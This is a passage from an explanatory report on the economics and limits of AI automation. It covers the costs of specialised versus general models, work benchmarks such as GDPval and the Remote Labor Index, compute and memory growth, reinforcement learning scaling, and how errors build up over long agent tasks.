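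Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, found the same problem in real data on computer vision. They went through US government descriptions of almost 20,000 work tasks and picked out 414 in private business that a vision system might do, such as checking trays for missing items. In a survey, people who knew the tasks estimated how accurate a replacement would have to be. The researchers then compared the cost of the workers' time over five years with the cost of a system that accurate:

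system cost = engineering + data + training + yearly (maintenance + retraining + running)

They discounted future years at 5 per cent. They assumed engineering would cost $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance, whatever the task. The cost of data and training depended on the task and rose steeply with the accuracy required.

One study gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6 per cent of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of maintaining it. Under the study's assumptions, a bakery would need at least about 150 bakers to recover the engineering costs.

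Svanberg and colleagues found that if each US firm had to build its own systems, the vision tasks worth automating would account for only 23 per cent of the pay for all vision tasks in the economy. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, the share of pay would rise only to 49 per cent, because many of the tasks take up a small part of a few people's jobs. If one system could do each task for the entire economy, the share would be 88 per cent.

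*Beyond AI Exposure* predicted that such sharing would be slow. A system that reads X-rays for broken bones may be useless for finding cancer in an ultrasound, and a vendor would have to persuade each firm separately for each task. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by members of the same team, predicted an initial wave of automation, then a slower phase in which automating further tasks would require new business models or much lower costs.

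General models have arguably supplied both. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a model that accepts images as well as text. A firm can try using it to check trays by describing the job in a few sentences, without first collecting thousands of labelled photographs. If the firm already pays for the model, it can try it on the next task without finding a new vendor.

Svanberg and colleagues thought general models were unlikely to displace specialised ones entirely, because progress might slow and because much of the necessary data is private. Progress has sped up since then, but private data is still an obstacle. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted a system to identify its industrial parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and AI companies are unlikely to have trained on those parts. Fable 5.2 can take in up to a million tokens per request, enough to include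 a fairly large catalogue, but the manufacturer would still have to test whether the model matched parts accurately enough.

The same group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has since lowered its estimate for firms that build their own systems. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) lets firms choose how much of a task to automate, and finds that about 11 per cent of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating. Most of the savings come from systems that do only part of a task. Good accuracy can be fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more, so it is often cheaper to leave the hard cases to people. When all firms with the same task share one service or agent, more tasks are worth automating and it makes sense to pay for a better model, which then typically does most of the task.

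### How wide the breadth is

These savings are real only if a general model does many kinds of work well enough for someone to pay for it. OpenAI's test *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations in nine sectors, with tasks that take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's. CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality* reports that in September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional on 47 per cent of the tasks. By December, OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for its own GPT-5.2.

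More recent results come from a variant of the test that compares models with one another. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), that model took the lead in February 2026 and was expected to beat its predecessor more than 85 per cent of the time, though it used over four times as many tokens.

Presentation may account for some of these scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Opus 4.1 won 14 per cent of comparisons on plain-text work and 48 per cent on slide presentations. OpenAI gave no reason for the difference, but The Decoder suspects that the file format influenced the human reviewers.

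The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, is a harder test made up of real freelance projects. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio production. They took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. When the index began, the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects to that standard. At about the same time, Opus 4.1 was winning or tying nearly half its comparisons on *GDPval*. The difference is probably partly because freelance clients want finished videos and three-dimensional models, while much office work ends in a document. Amateurish quality was the most common failing, affecting about 46 per cent of the failed projects, and about 36 per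 cent were incomplete.

Within about a year, the best agent went from completing one project in 40 to completing two in five. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, less than a year after the index began. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives figures that Anthropic published in November, with 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

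The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons from the index, but the method didn't work. Agents succeeded about as often on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. Some digital art or code that would take a person hours took them only minutes, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. When tasks span many kinds of work, the type of task can matter more than its length.

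METR also compared fields and found that in mid-2025 the best models had horizons of an hour or more on many reasoning and coding benchmarks, but only about two minutes at operating a computer through its screen. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a single figure such as 27 hours can't describe what a general model can do.

Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average against the standards Epoch sets for people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newer ones named in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.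 A report that meets two-thirds of the requirements can still save a colleague time, but someone has to identify the unmet requirements and complete the work.

Even a high score on tests like these would not mean that AI could take over whole occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on *GDPval* and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. For example, the Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves dealing directly with clients.

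### Where specialised systems keep an advantage

The strongest general models are expensive and slow. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes for an average task on Artificial Analysis's index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that many tasks already aren't worth its price. They therefore criticise choosing test occupations by their share of the economy, and built their own test around fields such as chip design and finance, where they think the best models will matter most. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Anthropic recommends a cheaper general model, Opus 5.5, for most coding and office work, at half the price per token.

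A small specialised network is still cheaper for simple work in very large volumes. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that a modest graphics chip, which cost 34 cents an hour to rent, could classify about 50 million images an hour, at less than a cent per million. No large language model comes near that price or speed, and a factory line that photographs every item needs both.

In the invented example, the general model's fees were $2,000 a year. If the work and the fees both grew about twentyfold, the fees would exceed $39,000 a year, and the $200,000 single-task system would become cheaper, provided it cost almost nothing to run. General models are therefore best suited to large numbers of small tasks, but a single task with enough volume can still justify its own system.

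Specialised systems can also come with stronger guarantees. An image classifier with ten labels can return only one of those ten, so its developer can measure how often it confuses each pair and decide what should happen when it does. Sometimes a mathematical proof is possible. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved safety properties of small neural networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Because each network took in only five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and chose among five pieces of advice, the researchers could prove statements about every input in a given range. Nobody can do this for a general model that accepts any text or image and can reply with anything. A buyer can test such a model on a sample of the work, but the sample may not cover new kinds of request.

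Many firms will probably use both general and single-task systems. A general agent can call a specialised program as a tool, and it can also write one. If coding agents cut the cost of building the single-task system in the example to under $100,000, the system would start to save money, and at under $15,000 it would cost less than the general model even at the original volume.

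## How growth in compute supports longer and more numerous tasks

Compute usually means the amount of calculation used to train and run AI, or the capacity of chips to supply it. A developer pays to train a general model once, but every task the model then does uses chips, memory and electricity. Growth in compute explains fairly directly why so many agents can run at once. It is less clear how much this growth explains why each agent can handle longer tasks, because at least one leading developer credits better methods with most of the recent progress.

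### Training, reinforcement learning and inference

General training in text prediction is what gives a model its breadth. The number of arithmetic operations it takes is roughly

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, C is about 6 × 10^24. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers get the most from a budget by raising N and D about equally, and that the model's prediction error follows

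L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

E is the error no model can avoid, because language is partly unpredictable. A hundred times the compute allows ten times the parameters and ten times the text. This cuts the second term to 46 per cent and the third to 52 per cent of their previous values, so the avoidable error falls by only about half. Developers have still found the extra compute worth paying for, because the error falls on nearly every subject in the training text at once. GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as GPT-3.

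Text prediction teaches a model less about acting, because text contains few examples of someone noticing a mistake and recovering from it. Published code, for instance, rarely records the failed commands that came before the working version. Reinforcement learning supplies such examples. A developer might give the model a software project with failing tests, let it make dozens of attempts, score each one, and adjust the parameters to make the steps in the better attempts more likely. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. Longer tasks require longer attempts, so each score takes more compute to obtain.

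Using more compute to run the trained model (inference) can also make an agent more capable. The model can write out more reasoning before it chooses an action, or try the whole task several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, that chance is 83 per cent.

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same problems. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave an open model 250 attempts at each of a set of software repairs. The share it repaired at least once rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent with all 250. Independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100 per cent. Repeated attempts are also useful only if a person or program can identify the one that worked.

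Inference compute lets many agents run at the same time. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem totaled 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent running for about a century.

### Why a long working record strains memory

A model uses everything already in its record to produce each new token. For an agent, that record includes the files it has opened and the errors it has encountered. Reprocessing the whole record for every token would be very wasteful, so the chips store intermediate results for each earlier token in the KV cache (short for "keys" and "values"). They must then read this cache and the model's parameters each time they produce a token.

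One reading of the parameters can serve many agents at once, but each agent has its own cache. For B agents with n tokens each in their records, the time it takes to read everything for one step is about

t ≈ (W + B · n · c) / bandwidth

where W is the size of the model, c is the size of the cache per token, and bandwidth is the rate at which data moves out of memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model takes up 500 gigabytes, the cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second. When each record is 8,000 tokens long, it takes about 1,800 agents for their caches to equal the size of the model. At 128,000 tokens it takes about 110. With more agents than that, the chips spend most of their reading time on the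 agents' histories.

The amount of calculation grows too, since the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Epoch AI combined both effects and checked the result against 111 test runs, in which the chips reached about 65 per cent of their stated calculation speed and only 30 per cent of their stated bandwidth. It then estimated how much output all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce if they ran only Kimi K2.6. The estimate was 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens per request and 500 million with 128,000, so making the input 16 times as long cut the output by a factor of 40.

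The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for agents, because the formula is based on the chips processing the whole input from scratch for every request. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents mostly reread what they have already seen, based on traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. That traffic included 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people. A provider that keeps an agent's cache between turns can skip most of the repeated calculation, but it has to store the cache while the agent waits for a test to finish, which takes a lot of memory if the agent has a long record. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes providers moving caches out of the chips' fast memory into ordinary memory and solid-state drives.

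### How fast capacity is growing

Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, tracks the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. That figure grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when data centers installed Nvidia's H100 chip on a large scale, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further since then, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the evidence for this statistically insignificant and suggest that any slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but Epoch AI notes that the company had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

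Computing power alone is a poor guide to how many agents the chips can run, for the reasons given in the Kimi example. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Jason Li (2026) therefore built an index that also includes memory and the speed of communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines this index with chip sales and finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Computing power alone grew 2.6-fold over the same period, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each unit of computing power could thus support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier (4.6 ÷ 2.6), largely because newer chips have better memory and connections.

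The 4.6-fold figure covers one year in which many buyers moved to a new kind of chip, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Its May estimate, based on longer trends, was lower. Memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and computing power 3.4-fold, and the slower of the two limits overall growth in the long run.

### How many agents the chips could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how much work the hardware could do if companies used it to run agents. They started with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They used projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be built. A GB300 has about 288 gigabytes, so every billion gigabytes is enough for about 3.5 million chips.

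They multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Here, an agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Artificial Analysis directly measures how many agents a system can run at once by replaying recorded coding sessions on it and adding more until the agents respond too slowly.

The last step turns agents into workers. An agent that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so

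full-time workers = chips × agents per chip × 168 / 40

Li and Bye calculate that the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Since one agent works as many hours as 4.2 employees, this is equivalent to about 33 million to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion agents as the upper bound. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

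These figures measure hours rather than finished work. An agent can do more in an hour than a person, or spend the hour on something a colleague has to throw away. The figures also include all the hardware, even the chips that developers will need for training and research. Elsewhere in the article, Li and Bye assume that only 20 per cent of compute serves paying customers. At that share, the top models would supply as many hours as 28 million to 140 million employees. Slow construction of data centers could delay even that, and the strongest model of 2027 may well need more memory per agent than today's.

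A year earlier, Epoch AI estimated that companies like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The two estimates cover different hardware and define a worker differently, so the difference between them isn't a growth rate. The older estimate's wide interval still shows how much these figures depend on what one agent is supposed to accomplish.

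### Compute or better methods?

Growth in compute seems to be only part of what made autonomous AI possible. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

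Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a fifth of that, so they should have been weaker than Grok 4 if raw training compute were what mattered most.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) offers an outside estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability was falling about sixfold a year. The estimate comes from putting scores from many benchmarks on a common scale, with a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. At that rate, 10^26 operations in 2026 would do as much as 6 × 10^26 operations a year earlier, which is slightly more than Grok 4 used.

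If compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency sixfold, the combined effect is the same as 30 times the compute with unchanged methods. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 53 per cent of that increase. Ho and colleagues' figure therefore suggests that compute and methods contribute about equally at a developer whose training runs keep growing at the usual rate, and that methods contribute a much larger share at one whose runs don't. The figure is fairly uncertain, and Epoch AI, where Ho works, calls the research an early attempt at stitching benchmarks together. If outsiders have overestimated the compute behind the newest models, as Kaplan says, they have probably underestimated recent gains in efficiency.

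Some of what is called "algorithmic progress" also depends on compute, though, because developers find better methods by experiment. A team with a new idea trains several small models with it and several without it, checks whether the advantage grows or shrinks with model size, and drops most of the ideas it tests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training of the models it sold. A figure of 10^26 operations for a final training run excludes the compute used for experiments and unreleased models, and may also exclude the compute a larger model used to write some of the training text.

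Some improvements produce large gains only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known improvements on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, while an earlier estimate had put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Most of the gain they could eventually explain came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, so a developer with little compute would have gained much less from the switch.

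Agents now use research compute as well. *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two positions are compatible if much of the benefit of compute comes from its use before the final training run. In that case, compute directly limits how many agents can run, but its effect on the length of their tasks depends on what researchers discover with it.

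### Whether reinforcement learning can keep growing

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches models to act, can keep improving them. A model learns from every token when it predicts text, but it learns at most one bit from a whole task attempt if the only feedback is a pass or a fail. If it passes 1 per cent of the time, it learns about 0.08 bits per attempt on average. The information gained per unit of compute therefore falls as attempts grow from a few hundred tokens to millions.

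A second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), tries to measure the effect. It uses charts OpenAI published of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics exam with varying amounts of compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent. Ord reads the companion chart as showing that reinforcement learning would need a ten-thousandfold increase in compute for the same gain. Large increases were practical while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of total training compute. Once it uses as much compute as general training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large.

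The charts cover one model and one exam, and better methods can change the slope. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare training recipes. Some recipes reached a given score with less compute, and some had a higher ceiling, but every recipe had one, which partly supports Ord. Developers can also get more than one bit of information from a long attempt by scoring its parts, but only if the parts have checkable results.

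Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that in early 2025 the AI companies themselves expected to keep up their pace of scaling reinforcement learning for only one or two years. Growth in METR's time horizons had not slowed by November 2026, but that doesn't refute Ord, who expected most of the effect from 2027 onward and noted that horizons could keep rising simply because companies spend more on inference.

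OpenAI argues that revenue can cover the rising costs, because more compute produces better models, better models bring in customers, and those customers pay for the next round of compute. This works only if the value of the work grows as fast as the cost of producing it. If an employer values a task only by the human hours it replaces, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, which isn't enough to cover a tenfold increase in training costs.

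### Memory, power and money

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest physical limit in Li and Bye's estimate. Agents increase demand for it because their long records take up memory on every chip. Downing reports that agents could also worsen an existing shortage of ordinary memory.

Electricity supply also limits compute growth. AI chips draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. One Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost roughly $35 billion. Artificial Analysis now reports how many agents a system can run per megawatt, since some buyers can get more chips but not more electricity.

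Money may run short before either does. The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at that rate. *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026) discusses total spending of more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade, and whether that much debt could raise interest rates and bankrupt countries that gain little from AI.

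For a while, the leading developers can increase their compute faster than the chip supply grows by taking a larger share of the chips. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, its share would rise 1.6-fold a year, going from a tenth of the total to all of it within five years. Epoch AI concludes that the whole buildout would then have to accelerate, which would take dramatic economic changes because capital spending is already near $1 trillion a year.

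### A shortage or a glut

In May 2026 Epoch AI compared the 3.4-fold annual growth in supply with signs of growth in demand. The number of tokens Google processed had risen about tenfold in a year, and so had an estimate for all providers. Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure is eight times what the chips in its Kimi example could supply for the longest inputs.

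By then there were signs of strain on the supply of compute. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours and lowered a default setting for how Claude Code's model thinks. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as Codex reached four million developers a week.

None of this measures demand at a fixed price. People use more tokens partly because tokens get cheaper, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the growth comes from small models that need few chips. The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the squeeze in early 2026 is temporary. He attributes it to sudden demand from essentially one use, software development, at a time when a trillion dollars or more of new data centers was on the way.

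There could also be too little demand for those data centers. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, points out that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, but prices have fallen almost as fast. Selling ten times as many tokens at a tenth of the price brings in no extra revenue. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute in their estimate served customers at current prices, it would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers keep up their recent fivefold growth, their revenue will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Selling the rest of that compute would require more customers than current growth would bring, or much lower prices.

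A shortage would affect long agentic tasks most, because they use the most memory per token. Epoch AI expects providers to raise the price of their largest models and reserve them for work that justifies the price, such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller models. A glut would make it cheap enough to run agents on tasks of little value, provided someone has time to check the results.

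## How errors build up over a long task

Growth in compute makes it affordable to run an agent for hours, but every step gives it another chance to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99^100). If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance is 90 per cent.

This calculation assumes that all steps are equally risky, that mistakes are independent and that a single mistake ruins the task. Under those assumptions, the number of steps an agent can complete with overall success probability s is

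H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where p is its success rate per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests made up of short questions understate progress. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent is a gain of less than one point on such a test, but it raises the number of steps an agent can finish half the time from 69 to 693.

### The half-life model

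Steps are awkward to count in real work, because one might be opening a file and the next writing a whole program. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses skilled human time instead. In this model an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. The probability of success on a task of length t is then

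S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that finishes half of its one-day tasks will finish a quarter of its two-day tasks.

Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p and solving for t gives t = h · log₂(1/p). For an agent with a half-life of h = 10 hours, this formula gives the following results.

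| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | about 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 52 seconds |

A programmer might give this agent a ten-hour job, since a failed attempt wastes only some computing and the time it takes to notice the failure. An employer who can accept one wrong payroll run in a hundred could trust it with only nine minutes of work. Cutting a longer job into nine-minute pieces doesn't help by itself. An eight-hour day contains about 55 such pieces, and the chance that all of them go right is 57 per cent, the same as the formula gives for a single eight-hour task.

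The model also implies a long wait for high reliability. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a difference of about six doublings. Horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote, so agents would take about three and a half years to go from completing tasks of a given length half the time to completing them 99% of the time. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, that would take just under two years, and going from 99% to 99.9% would take roughly another year.

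### How well the model fits

Ord fitted the half-life curve to METR's 2025 results and found that it fit them about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number per model instead of two. The half-life curve fit some models better than others. Under the formula, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about a quarter (15 minutes against 59), a difference Ord considers within the margin of error.

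People did much better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 per cent of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If their chance of success had halved with every additional 1.5 hours of task length, they would have succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time at 12 hours. They may have been better than AI at repairing their own mistakes. Ord points out that pooling results from people of different ability could also produce this pattern.

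In February 2026 Ord largely abandoned the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a reanalysis that added a second number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, failure becomes less likely the further an agent gets. The estimates were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a half-life of 10 hours, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the chance of finishing a 40-hour task from 6% to 20%, but shortens the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, from nine minutes to about half a minute.

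METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than this one and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that such horizons are "deeply uncertain". Nobody has measured the nine-minute figure, so it is best taken as an illustration of how steeply the allowable task length falls.

### Why retrying helps less than it should

A 50 per cent success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR has partial evidence on this for GPT-5, from tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the horizon METR first estimated for that model. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, six runs would all have had the same result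 on only about 3 per cent of them.

The pattern holds across METR's data. In 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent if runs had been independent. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes these figures from Nguyen and Fithian. They had to allow for this correlation in their statistical model because a task's general difficulty and an AI model's general ability don't fully describe how well that model suits that task.

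Someone who can recognise a correct result would have a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one from four independent attempts at even odds. With GPT-5's pattern, and assuming even odds on the mixed tasks, four attempts give only a 65 per cent chance. No number of attempts would raise it above 67 per cent, because the model cannot do a third of the tasks.

The same pattern is good news for a firm that gives an agent one kind of job repeatedly. If the agent can do that job, it may succeed far more than 50 per cent of the time. But confirming this takes a lot of testing. Six successes in six runs are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 39 per cent. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 per cent.

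Differences between tasks also weaken the evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the others. It will succeed on 52 per cent of four-hour tasks and 47 per cent of eight-hour tasks. With a single half-life, the rate would have fallen from 52 to 27 per cent. The overall success rate falls more slowly because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind, even though the agent's failure rate stays constant within each task.

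Zhao proved that a curve of success against task length can't show whether the failure rate falls within a task. Repeated runs reveal more because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. Zhao used them and found no evidence in METR's data that the failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's original data set, the rate seemed to rise. This conclusion holds only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard for an agent as a separate one-hour task.

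### When one error leads to another

Zhao tested that assumption with a chain of simple sums, each using the result of the one before, and found that it did not hold. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, was given either 24 steps or the same 24 followed by 24 more. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. In a follow-up experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8 per cent at the end of a short task and 13.4 per cent in the middle of a long one.

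Most of the effect on this model came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of a larger effect. Both models are small and neither was acting as an agent, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial systems. Still, the results show that a model can do worse on a step merely because the step belongs to a longer task.

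A model's own mistakes can have a similar effect. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of still being correct after 15 turns. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 per cent per turn, its chance of still being correct would not have dropped below even until turn 69.

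To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they corrected all the earlier answers, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. As they put more wrong answers into the record, accuracy at turn 100 fell in both large and small models. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. They found the same effect in more realistic agent tests, including one of online shopping.

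The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing earlier turns from the record helped models without this training, but telling them to check their own work solved only part of the problem. Most leading agents now reason before they act, so they are probably less prone to this kind of decline than the models of early 2025.

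Agents have also become better at recovering from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of METR's paper on time horizons, attributes part of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and self-awareness in carrying out tasks. METR's staff sorted a sample of failed runs by cause. An early GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 failures, while the later o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But half of o1's failures came from giving up too soon.

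Recovery changes the arithmetic a great deal. If an agent makes a mistake on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those mistakes, its chance of finishing n steps is about

(1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes mistakes on 1 per cent of steps and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, it completes a 100-step task 90 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if it repairs none. It would get the same improvement from making a tenth as many mistakes.

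### Consistency on easy tasks

If mistakes became rare enough, recovery would hardly matter. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how close 18 models are to that point, using questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. They scored 100 per cent when one success in four tries was enough, so they had the necessary skills but didn't apply them every time.

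The test is somewhat harsher than everyday use, because it includes only starting questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got wrong. It also leaves out tools, which might catch some mistakes. Pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This is a particular concern for agents that work by looking at a screen. An agent that misread one screen in 30 would have about an even chance of making a mistake within 20 screens.

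Agents that use tools are inconsistent too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton had 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, attempt each task five times. The tasks involved either web research or handling airline customers' requests. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a model's runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They reported low consistency for every model, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. One possible reason is that larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

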